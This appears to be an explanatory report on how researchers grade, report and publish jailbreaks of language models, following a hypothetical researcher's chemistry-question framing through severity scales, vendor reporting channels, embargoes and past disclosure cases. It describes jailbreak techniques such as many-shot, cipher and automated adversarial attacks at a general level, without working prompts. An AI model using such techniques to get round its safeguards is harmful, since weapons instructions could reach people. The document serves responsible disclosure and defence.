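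Each term runs from 0 to 1. The formula isn't limited to cybersecurity, but it can give a harmless technique a high score. On the formula alone, a technique that worked on every vendor, model and subject would score 7 out of 10 even if its outputs posed no danger, whereas CJS would score it zero. A grader could sensibly use CJS to judge how urgent a finding is and the share of vendors affected to judge how many companies need to hear about it.

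A jailbreak's seriousness also depends on where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Software security has had the same problem with CVSS, whose scores don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected machine. American federal agencies for years used these scores to set repair deadlines, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced that approach with one that considers such circumstances. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip the extra work of adjusting jailbreak scores to their own systems, as they did with CVSS.

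### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which AI companies exchange information about flaws, later released a similar scale called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0, which scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four measures that closely match Anthropic's. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The framework adds severity and likelihood to produce a final rating from low to critical.

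The Forum made capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. This should reduce the jump that affects the Amazon report under Anthropic's draft, since a jailbreak with a very small gain can't become severe just because it is easy and well known. The top score for capability gain is also defined more clearly, as the jailbroken model performing about as well in cyberattacks as one with no safeguards. A zero means that the provider should handle the finding through its ordinary policies, not that anyone should ignore it.

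The scoring of ease of discovery has also changed, judging by Tom's Hardware's description. A technique scores zero if finding it takes a lot of computing power, special infrastructure or privileged access, so a researcher's silence would not by itself lower the score. It scores three if anyone can look it up, so publication can still raise the grade.

The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then, so it is too early for companies to have adopted it properly. The Forum's backing still matters because OpenAI, which was not on Anthropic's list in June, now belongs to the group developing the standard. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Membership doesn't commit a company to publishing its grades or letting anyone else check them, and the Forum's version covers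 only cybersecurity.

### Grading Bos's finding

Neither scale covers Bos's chemistry questions. By analogy, her thirteen answers would score zero for capability gain, because they are in any school textbook. On that score alone, her finding would be rated informational.

But she has graded only the answers and left out the technique. If her framing worked as often on harmful questions as it did on her harmless ones with the first provider's chatbot, eight times out of ten, it would exceed FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak in that field. It might also fail on all harmful questions, since a classifier could recognize truly dangerous chemistry that her harmless questions never touched. An accurate grade would be zero demonstrated harm and unknown possible harm.

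Bos can better judge how serious the jailbreak is without querying either chatbot again. She can record the dates, the model versions and every failed attempt, then have a colleague try the framing on the open-weight model with harmless questions to see whether it takes skill to use. Someone with permission has to test it on the protected models to find out whether it unlocks dangerous answers, so she has a reason to tell the two providers even though she has obtained nothing dangerous. Her results don't yet justify calling the government.

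## Reporting a jailbreak to those who can fix it

Bos has a reason to tell two companies about her framing. A good report lets a stranger at each company reproduce what she saw without spreading anything the safeguards should have blocked.

### What a report contains

Anthropic publishes detailed reporting instructions, although it wrote them for conventional security flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated February 14, 2025), it asks for the type and severity of the flaw, a summary, technical details, the location, steps to reproduce it, evidence such as screenshots, the possible impact and any suggested fix. Each report should cover one flaw and mention any plans to publish. For jailbreaks, Anthropic asks only for enough detail to replicate the problem.

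Developers need more information to fix a jailbreak than most reporting forms collect. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it (a website, an API or another company's product) and where the reporter was, because laws differ by country. Most systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A reporter should also add the date and time, since a provider can change its classifiers without renaming the model.

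The report should also include a success rate. A model's answers vary, so a jailbreak that worked for the reporter may fail when the company's staff try it. If it works on 30% of attempts, someone who tries it three times has a 34% chance of failing every time, and may close the report. A figure such as "12 of 40 fresh chats" helps staff judge how many times to try. The reporter should also describe what happened when she asked the same questions without the jailbreak. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the safeguard would have blocked them anyway.

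*ADVERSA* (2026) describes successful jailbreaks of commercial models that the researchers did not report to any vendor before publication, because the techniques were already widely known. But the results of FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* show that companies don't always block known techniques. A company may not know that a familiar technique still works on a particular version of its model, and a short note saying so takes little effort to write.

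### What to leave out

The company needs to know the technique more urgently than the harmful answer it produces. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, he redacted the screenshots that showed instructions for a chemical weapon. A reporter has nothing to redact when harmless questions can demonstrate the technique, as Bos's textbook questions do.

Staff may later need the full text to judge whether a dangerous answer is accurate. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a public set of cleaned-up prompts and a restricted set of full transcripts, which the researchers shared only with affected providers and, in confidence, with peer reviewers. They could also give both groups a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has altered the archive. FAR.AI also sent unredacted transcripts privately to the companies concerned.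 A sensible first message therefore describes the technique, includes redacted evidence and offers the rest through the company's preferred secure channel.

Reports should not include child sexual abuse material, real or generated, because submitting it may be illegal even as evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems offer any guidance on this. Google is a partial exception because it directs researchers to its process for reporting illegal content.

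### Where to send it

The table lists the main channels, with the date of the most recent information on each.

| Company | Channel | What it accepts | Terms | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model safety bug bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Application and NDA; up to $35,000 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public web form | Universal biology jailbreaks | No application or NDA mentioned | March 2026 |
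| Anthropic | Email | Other jailbreaks and safety problems | Enough detail to replicate | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | HackerOne program | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid, no NDA | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Bio Bounty Program | Universal biology jailbreaks | Private, with NDA; up to $50,000 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | Abuse and safety risks, but not jailbreaks | Public and paid | March 2026 |
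| OpenAI | Content report form | Harmful content and safety incidents | Separate from the bounties | May 2026 |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form | Individual answers | No promise of action | August 2026 |
| xAI | Safety email address | Problems with the model | Outside its bug bounty | August 2026 |
| Meta | None identified for jailbreaks | | Excluded from its disclosure program | August 2026 |

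Anthropic announced the Fable 5 program on June 30, 2026, in the same post as the end of the export controls. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic's two posts about the program don't include those terms. The description is plausible, though, because Anthropic makes the same promises about timing and reporting to others in its general bug bounty rules, dated May 7, 2026.

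The program covers one model and one kind of harm. It also doesn't pay, which could matter. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on a black market.

Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy directs jailbreak reports to its user-safety email address, but its May 2026 bounty rules give a different address. Someone who isn't sure which to use can write to both. Anthropic has also closed an older disclosure program on HackerOne and now sends that program's visitors to its general bounty, which excludes jailbreaks.

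### Is there really nowhere to report?

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers who can't join a bounty, or won't sign its NDA, have no safe way to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to developers. For biology at Anthropic, this is wrong. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a help page dated March 16, links to a form for submitting universal biology jailbreaks. The page doesn't mention an application or an NDA, and it doesn't promise a reply. The claim is more accurate for chemical and nuclear weapons, which the form doesn't cover. For those, researchers outside the bounties have only Anthropic's general addresses.

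Their quotations about NDAs are accurate. Both Anthropic and OpenAI used the wording in their program pages.

They also say that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. The evidence is good for Google. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025 and quote Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreaks. The evidence is weaker for Meta. They quote Meta as excluding AI flaws that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which would rule out many jailbreaks but not all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote xAI's bounty program, which puts "model issues" out of scope and refers people to a safety email address.

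Companies commonly exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, but that doesn't always mean they ignore reports of them. Of the 11 vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted them as eligible. Anthropic also excludes them from its general bounty, but asks people to report them by email. The exclusion does more harm when nobody answers reports sent to the alternative address. Barton-Cooper, for example, got only an automated reply from xAI.

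Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, not because the risks differ in severity. The timing of the Fable 5 program supports their view. But there is also a safety reason to treat the two fields differently. If a cyber jailbreak reveals a software flaw, the software's maker can patch it, whereas nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon once they are out.

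### Google's objection to disclosure programs

Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave). In the policy Piao and colleagues examined, Google adds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them, since Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique in less than three weeks. Google could answer that this fix addressed a single technique and made the model flag harmless requests more often.

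Even if Google is right about how long a fix takes, that is a poor reason not to accept reports, because a company can't start fixing a weakness it hasn't heard of. The argument about the user's own session is reasonable for a rude answer but not for weapons instructions, which could hurt people outside the session.

Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment. A user can also file a legal complaint explaining why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google warns that this may not lead to any action. Both tools are for reporting individual bad answers, so a researcher can't properly use them to describe a technique that produces hundreds.

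### What reply to expect, and what to do without one

Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days. It is unclear whether this includes jailbreaks, since the same policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models from its scope. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI include a commitment on response times.

Replies to jailbreak reports vary widely. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how its researchers emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20 but got no meaningful feedback. They found no other way to report a jailbreak, although Anthropic's bounty rules had listed a second address since at least May 7. They then wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses they found on Anthropic's papers, and one promised to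 pass the report on. OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its content report form.

Working with a government partner seems to help. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that two companies received at least six weeks' notice before publication, and that both reproduced the attack with the British AI Security Institute and were working on defenses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say institutional standing offers little advantage, but FAR.AI at least gets a hearing, which many independent researchers don't.

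Someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing for a week or two can resend the report through the company's other channels, noting when it was first sent, and then try a named member of its safety staff. If that fails, she can contact an independent coordinator. She should keep copies of every message to show that she tried to warn the company.

She should not threaten to publish in order to get attention. Anthropic won't protect a reporter who makes threats or demands payment as a condition of disclosure. She can still give a planned publication date, which Anthropic asks for. Longpre and colleagues found that companies and coordinators consider publication plans critical for deciding which reports to handle first, but only two of the reporting forms in the study ask about them.

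Reporting is also risky for the researcher, because a jailbreak report can amount to admitting a breach of the usage policy. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its disclosure policy, but it isn't clear that the promise covers the model testing that the policy excludes. Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Even anonymity may not help much, since a provider can search its logs for the exact prompts in the report and find the account that sent them.

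### Does fear of liability explain the silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies leave reports unanswered on purpose. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. They also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and later backed away from it.

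The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that this concern affects how it handles jailbreak reports. In May, OpenAI answered within days.

The argument is also weak because an unanswered email is still a record, and an automated reply helps to prove that it arrived. A plaintiff could use a report that the company ignored at least as easily as one that led to a fix. So fear of liability is a better reason for a company to have no reporting channel than to ignore the one it has.

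Piao and colleagues collected the reasons that vendors give for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors said such flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that they couldn't reproduce the flaws, four that the risk was low and two that they couldn't patch them. Liability is not among the reasons, but this is only weak evidence against the theory that vendors exclude AI flaws because they fear lawsuits, since a company with that fear would be unlikely to say so in a published policy.

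Overwork is a simpler explanation. The CVE Program (2026), which catalogues publicly known software flaws, held a forum in July on using AI to find them. Participants said a growing number of reports is adding to the work of checking and fixing flaws. Teams that handle jailbreak reports may have the same problem, and companies with several inboxes can also lose a report between teams.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side channel, a flaw that leaks information through a by-product of how a system runs. Its researchers told 28 AI providers about the flaw, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups, so jailbreak reports aren't the only ones that go unanswered. xAI fixed the side channel within about two months, but two months after that it sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply. The difference could be due to fear of liability, or to an attentive security team and a neglected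 safety inbox.

Companies that fear liability should be less likely to answer the most serious reports, which would do the most damage in court, while overworked companies should answer those first. Barton-Cooper's report was very serious and got no human reply, which fits fear of liability, but it is one case. Overwork and poor routing seem more likely for now, because they also explain why Anthropic invited jailbreak reports and then gave no useful answer to one.

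### Why jailbreaks are harder to coordinate than software bugs

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company is responsible for the flaw, can fix it and can say when the fix is ready, which is often not the case with jailbreaks.

A technique that works on several companies' models has to be reported to each of them, and each extra recipient could leak it. If each of 28 recipients had a 2% chance of leaking a flaw during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be 43%. Companies also work at different speeds. The *Whisper Leak* researchers started notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined to act. The researchers published in November. Waiting longer would have kept the flaw hidden from users whose providers had declined to fix it.

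Researchers who report a jailbreak in an open-weight model may have no fix to wait for. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that nobody can patch these models centrally, because copies are already on other people's computers. A report can still help the developer train the next version, and companies that host the current one can add their own filters.

A provider's fix may only make the jailbreak less reliable. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider and the reporter therefore need to agree on what counts as fixed, such as a maximum success rate across a specified set of variations. The reporter also needs permission to test the fix, because testing it means trying to circumvent the safeguard again.

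A jailbreak report can remain useful after the fix. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty, British and American government testers, and academic papers to measure how well models perform once jailbroken. A provider can likewise rerun old submissions whenever it changes a safeguard.

Fixing a jailbreak can also make the product worse for other users. If a new filter wrongly blocked one in 1,000 harmless requests, a service that handles ten million harmless requests a day would block 10,000 of them. The company might reasonably decide that a minor jailbreak doesn't justify this. An embargo that lasts until the fix would then never end, so the agreement should also say what happens if the company decides not to fix the jailbreak.

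### Shared reporting systems

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to machine learning because people were reporting the technology's harms ad hoc. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a later paper with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It identifies the problems as the lack of a reporting culture, too few disclosure channels and no legal protection for outside testers, and offers a standard report template and wording that companies can adopt to protect researchers.

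Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute also argued in 2025 that companies could adapt their practices for disclosing software vulnerabilities to cover ways of bypassing AI safeguards. This advice was for companies and did not give researchers a new place to send reports.

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released on July 1, 2026, is the most concrete result of this work. It turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise the reporter has up to 30 fields available but must complete only six. She can download the report without identifying herself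 or choose who should receive it.

FLARE-AI could save a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But at its release the tool was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and its developers have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but this doesn't commit them to acting on the reports they receive.

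One of its connections is to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated companies' repairs of software flaws since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice and assign a CVE identifier, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw. Assigning one to a jailbreak would be a change, since the cipher researchers say jailbreaks don't get CVE identifiers. CERT/CC can't make companies change a model.

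The Frontier Model Forum already has an information-sharing agreement, but only member companies can use it, and there are no published figures on how many jailbreaks they have fixed as a result.

The US government plans a clearinghouse too. Anthropic says it will take part in the one established under section 2(d) of the executive order of June 2, 2026, which it describes as an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. That description better fits software flaws that a model discovers than jailbreaks of the model itself, so the clearinghouse may not handle jailbreaks. Carnegie Mellon expects CERT/CC and FLARE-AI to be able to send reports to it, but neither Carnegie Mellon nor Anthropic describes any results so far. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so officials may learn of a serious one that someone reports to the company.

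Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would check submitters' identities, grade their jailbreaks, notify every affected company and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Participating companies would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each took to fix its models. FLARE-AI and CERT/CC already cover parts of the intake and coordination, but nobody has yet set up the independent grading, the jointly funded rewards or the public record of repair times.

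### What Bos should send

Bos should write to the two companies separately, as Anthropic's disclosure policy recommends for flaws that affect several services. Each report can include her framing and all ten questions, because none of the answers is dangerous. She should add the model versions, the dates, how she reached each chatbot and her plan to submit a workshop paper in six weeks. She should also say that she hasn't tried any harmful questions or asked anyone else to.

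She should make different claims in the two reports. She can tell the first company that its safeguards blocked all ten plain questions and that her framing got answers to eight of them. She never asked the second company's model the plain questions, so its five answers don't show that her framing had any effect. The model might have answered the same five, or more, without the framing. She should tell the second company this and ask it to run the comparison.

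If the first company is Anthropic, she should email both of its addresses, because the biology form and the Fable 5 program are the wrong places to report a chemistry jailbreak. If it is OpenAI, she can use the content report form. In either case she should mention the warning on her account, since the staff who read jailbreak reports may not be the ones who sent it. She should also report the framing to the developer of the open-weight model in which she first noticed it, although the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

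## Deciding what to publish and when

Once Bos has reported her framing, she still has to decide how much of it to put in her workshop paper. A jailbreak study has several parts that she can publish separately: the results, a general description of the method, the code, the exact prompts and the models' answers. She can also delay some parts or show them only to selected people.

### What each choice gives away

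| What the researcher publishes | What defenders get | What attackers get | What other researchers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Every developer can test its models the same day | A working attack before anyone has a fix | Everything |
| The method without the prompts | Enough to rebuild the attack and look for variations | A design they have to finish themselves | The approach, but not the exact figures |
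| Results only | A warning that a model fails, and how often | A hint that it's worth looking | Very little |
| Everything after a delay | A head start for the companies that the researcher warned | Nothing at first, then whatever still works | Everything, but late |
| Nothing, with private sharing | Full details for the chosen recipients | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Everything, if the researcher trusts them |

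Leaving the prompts out of a jailbreak paper mainly stops people with little skill or patience. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes software that turns published jailbreak papers into programs that run the attacks, so that researchers can compare models on the same tests. The paper acknowledges that this may also make misuse easier. If software can build a working attack from a published description, a capable attacker can too.

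Secrecy also harms research. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers, unsure what they may release, share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Others then can't reproduce the work, and the public hears about the flaws they found late or not at all.

How much the missing prompts matter depends on the model. A provider can change a commercial model at any time, so even a complete set of prompts may not reproduce last year's figures. An open-weight model stays the same, which makes the prompts much more useful for checking a result. But nobody can repair copies already downloaded, so the prompts also stay useful to attackers.

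MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has another reason to keep prompts private. Developers who knew them could tune their models to pass the test without making them safer in general. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore recommends describing a model's failures to developers in general terms, but not publishing the prompts, templates or attack code. Authorized auditors could examine the stored evidence, and timestamped submissions would show who found what first. This solves much of the reproducibility problem, but someone has to run the archive and choose the auditors, which is easier for a consortium than for an individual researcher.

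### OpenAI's publication policy

In its Sharing & Publication Policy, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API, "especially to understand and improve potential weaknesses and safety or bias problems". It asks researchers who notice a safety or security issue to submit it "immediately" through its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. The policy contains no waiting period before publication and no request to see a draft, and it doesn't distinguish between publishing a failure rate and publishing a working prompt.

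An older copy of OpenAI's policy also invited researchers to give advance notice of a publication, but did not require it. The newer text drops the invitation. The older copy is undated but probably dates from between March and October 2022, because it requires developers of social media applications to get approval through an "App Review" before they start. According to the changelog of OpenAI's usage policies, App Review began that March, and developers stopped having to wait for approval on October 25.

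OpenAI seems to have neglected the newer text, which gives authors stock wording for crediting GPT-3 and refers to a Content Policy that OpenAI merged into its usage policies in February 2023. But the text is contractually binding, because OpenAI wrote it into its business terms of November 2023 and requires individual users to comply with it under the current Terms of Use. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak without reporting it first may therefore breach the terms, even though OpenAI worded the duty as a polite request.

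It isn't obvious where a researcher should send a report. OpenAI's disclosure page invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and points to a bug bounty. OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty excludes minor jailbreaks, so the company could want to hear immediately about a jailbreak that isn't eligible for that bounty.

An exemption in OpenAI's 2024 usage policy used to protect researchers who followed this publication policy. The exemption is gone but the publication policy's duties remain, so a researcher can follow it fully and still lose her account for the testing behind her paper. She should probably follow it anyway, since a prompt report takes little effort and would help her in an appeal.

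The policy also warns that when a publication concerns security or misuse, OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". This could mean fixing the flaw or restricting the author's access. OpenAI would find it harder to suppress the answers the author quotes. Under the Terms of Use, customers own their output, so the company could hardly claim copyright in it. The terms do forbid presenting the output as human writing.

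### Publication terms elsewhere

Anthropic deals with publication mainly in its reporting programs. Its general bug bounty requires researchers only to agree with the company on when to publish, while its biology bounty requires them to get permission, so a researcher who plans to publish should consider this difference before choosing a program. The EU's code of practice makes the strongest promise on publication, but it protects only accepted evaluators, and most academics who test a chatbot are not among them.

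Some terms restrict what people do with results after publication. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. An artist could publish evidence that the model copied her work, but could lose access to the model if she used that evidence in court.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish flaws it finds in other companies' software than it gives researchers in its own bounties. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets no strict timeline. OpenAI may publish with the vendor's permission, or without it if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor can't be reached or doesn't respond, or the vendor hasn't acted diligently. These conditions are sensible for any finder, but the public terms of OpenAI's bounties state no such exceptions to the NDA.

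### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, on February 14, 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In an early experiment in withholding AI research, the company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

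OpenAI admitted it wasn't sure this was the right decision. It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model and hoped to limit how many did so at first, while the field discussed what to do.

Critics objected to both OpenAI's decision to withhold the model and the way it presented that decision. The digital rights group EFF argued that OpenAI's release strategy could have been much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) presented the case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but did not claim to know the answer.

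In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and shared two larger versions with selected partners. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters, and it said that misuse of that version or a partner's findings could change its release plans. It released the full model in November.

By then, OpenAI's partners at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The average score was 6.07 for the medium model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest, so credibility rose more with the release at six months than with the final one. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

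This result fits two explanations equally well. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Because GPT-2 was released only in stages, nobody could compare the outcome with that of an immediate release.

Staging is also harder for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak usually has no weak version to release first. OpenAI could release a weak version of GPT-2 and watch what people did with it. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can only stage the information, for example by publishing the failure rate in January and the method in March.

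### Attack papers from 2020 to 2024

Researchers who attacked models mostly chose to publish their methods. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) showed that GPT-2 could output text it had memorized, including one person's full name, address and phone number. The researchers told OpenAI what they had found and judged that the benefits of publicizing the attack outweighed the harm. Using a public model trained on public web pages limited that harm, but publication still revealed some sensitive information.

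In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues disclosed in full their research on an automated way of generating jailbreaks. They argued that the techniques were straightforward, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. The added harm seemed small to them "for the time being" because people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks. They told the companies hosting the commercial models before publication and expected the paper's examples to stop working as a result, but they doubted that the companies could fix the underlying weakness.

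Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI a fixed 90 days before publishing a way to extract training data from ChatGPT. They discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, and told OpenAI on August 30, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). The 90 days ended on November 28, and they published that month. The public learned of the flaw about 20 weeks after its discovery, and seven of those weeks passed before the researchers told OpenAI.

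Delaying publication was easier in this case than for most jailbreaks because the attack worked on only one of the commercial models the researchers tested, so one company could decide on a fix. There was also a strong reason to wait, because some of the extracted text contained people's contact details. The researchers had recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages for about $200, and anyone else could have done the same. After the 90 days, they wrote that it was "now safe to share this finding". 404 Media quoted that statement and tried to repeat the attack, but failed.

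Anthropic faced a different problem in 2024, because its researchers had found a technique that worked on its own models and its competitors'. Before publishing Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) on April 2, it briefed other AI developers and confidentially shared the details with academics. It doesn't say how much notice the other companies got. The post explains the technique openly and gives four reasons for publishing:

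- more researchers would speed up work on a fix
- companies and academics should get used to sharing such findings openly
- the attack was simple enough that someone else would probably find it soon
- current models did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", so it was better to work on the problem before they did

The last reason supported publishing in 2024, but it favours more caution now that OpenAI treats a released model as having critical cyber capabilities.

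Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that developers routinely tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them, following the model of coordinated disclosure in software security.

### Papers that withhold prompts

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers published their methods but withheld the parts that would be easiest to misuse. The 2025 paper *Unvalidated Trust* split its evidence into cleaned-up public prompts and restricted transcripts. *ADVERSA*, from March 2026, leaves out the exact prompts that worked and the descriptions of two test objectives. Its author reasoned that the general strategies were already in the literature, while precise wording could help attackers without adding much for researchers. Other researchers can request the missing material. The author must then decide who is a genuine safety researcher, as companies do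 when they vet people for access, but without their staff or identity checks.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes a different release plan. The code and trained attack models would be available to everyone, but a collection of the prompts they generate would not, because using the prompts "requires no technical skill or compute". Withholding the prompts protects against people who lack the skill or compute to run the code, but not against a competent attacker, who can generate more. The researchers accepted that risk because they thought it was small compared with the risk from existing jailbreaks, and because other academics could use the code to run more reliable tests.

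Sometimes a paper can't make its argument without publishing the jailbreak it studies. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares the language of one well-known jailbreak with patterns of coercive control in abusive relationships. Its authors concluded that the comparison required reproducing the jailbreak's text. They also named its creator, who publicly takes credit for it. The text was already circulating freely, so they expected the paper to do more to help security researchers than to spread the jailbreak.

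Researchers follow no common rule on what to publish and when. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, found that some researchers release their code, some delay releasing it, and some describe in their papers how they notified companies. The survey takes no position on which practice is right, but it recommends contacting providers before releasing an attack that transfers to their deployed models.

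In these papers, researchers have mostly withheld whatever takes the least skill to use. The skill required seems a better test of what to withhold than whether something is "the method" or "the prompt", since a method that fits in one sentence can be as easy to misuse as a prompt.

### What conferences, ethics boards and arXiv require

Conferences impose few hard limits on what authors publish about jailbreaks. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers, among other things, how they will safeguard data or models with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. ICML, another large machine learning conference, requires a statement about the work's broader impact. Neither requirement sets a notice period for the company whose model failed.

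Security conferences are more specific. In recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has told authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system to explain how they are handling disclosure. It has also said that giving 45 to 90 days' notice before publication is consistent with their ethical obligations. The 90 days that Nasr and colleagues allowed would fall within that range.

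University ethics boards often have little role in jailbreak research. In the United States they review research on human subjects, which does not include tests on a chatbot alone. *All you need to break LLMs* had no ethics review because one of its authors graded the answers and the study used no outside participants. A board has more reason to review work that exposes information about real people. For *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), researchers recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, from data that was already public. They handled this material in an isolated environment and warned the platforms before publishing.

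arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, has moderators who check that a submission is scholarly and on topic. It has no general requirement to notify a vendor. It also keeps earlier versions available after an author withdraws a paper, so a researcher who posts a working prompt there can't take it back.

Conference rules change from year to year, and a small workshop may have almost none. The author usually decides alone what to publish and when, before anyone else reads the paper.

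### Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more depends on factors such as whether defenders can do anything useful with the information and whether attackers would have discovered it anyway. They observe that AI researchers borrowed their views on openness from software security, where disclosure often favours defenders because companies can patch the flaw. They warn against assuming the same of AI research.

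The warning matters for jailbreaks because fixes often arrive quickly but remain incomplete. After Nasr and colleagues reported the flaw they had found, OpenAI blocked the attack. According to Security Affairs, the researchers said this only stopped people from using that exploit and didn't fix the model's underlying tendency to memorize its training data. A reporter for The Decoder could still get the attack to work on a version of the model hosted by Microsoft, so the attack was available to attackers before every copy of the model had been fixed.

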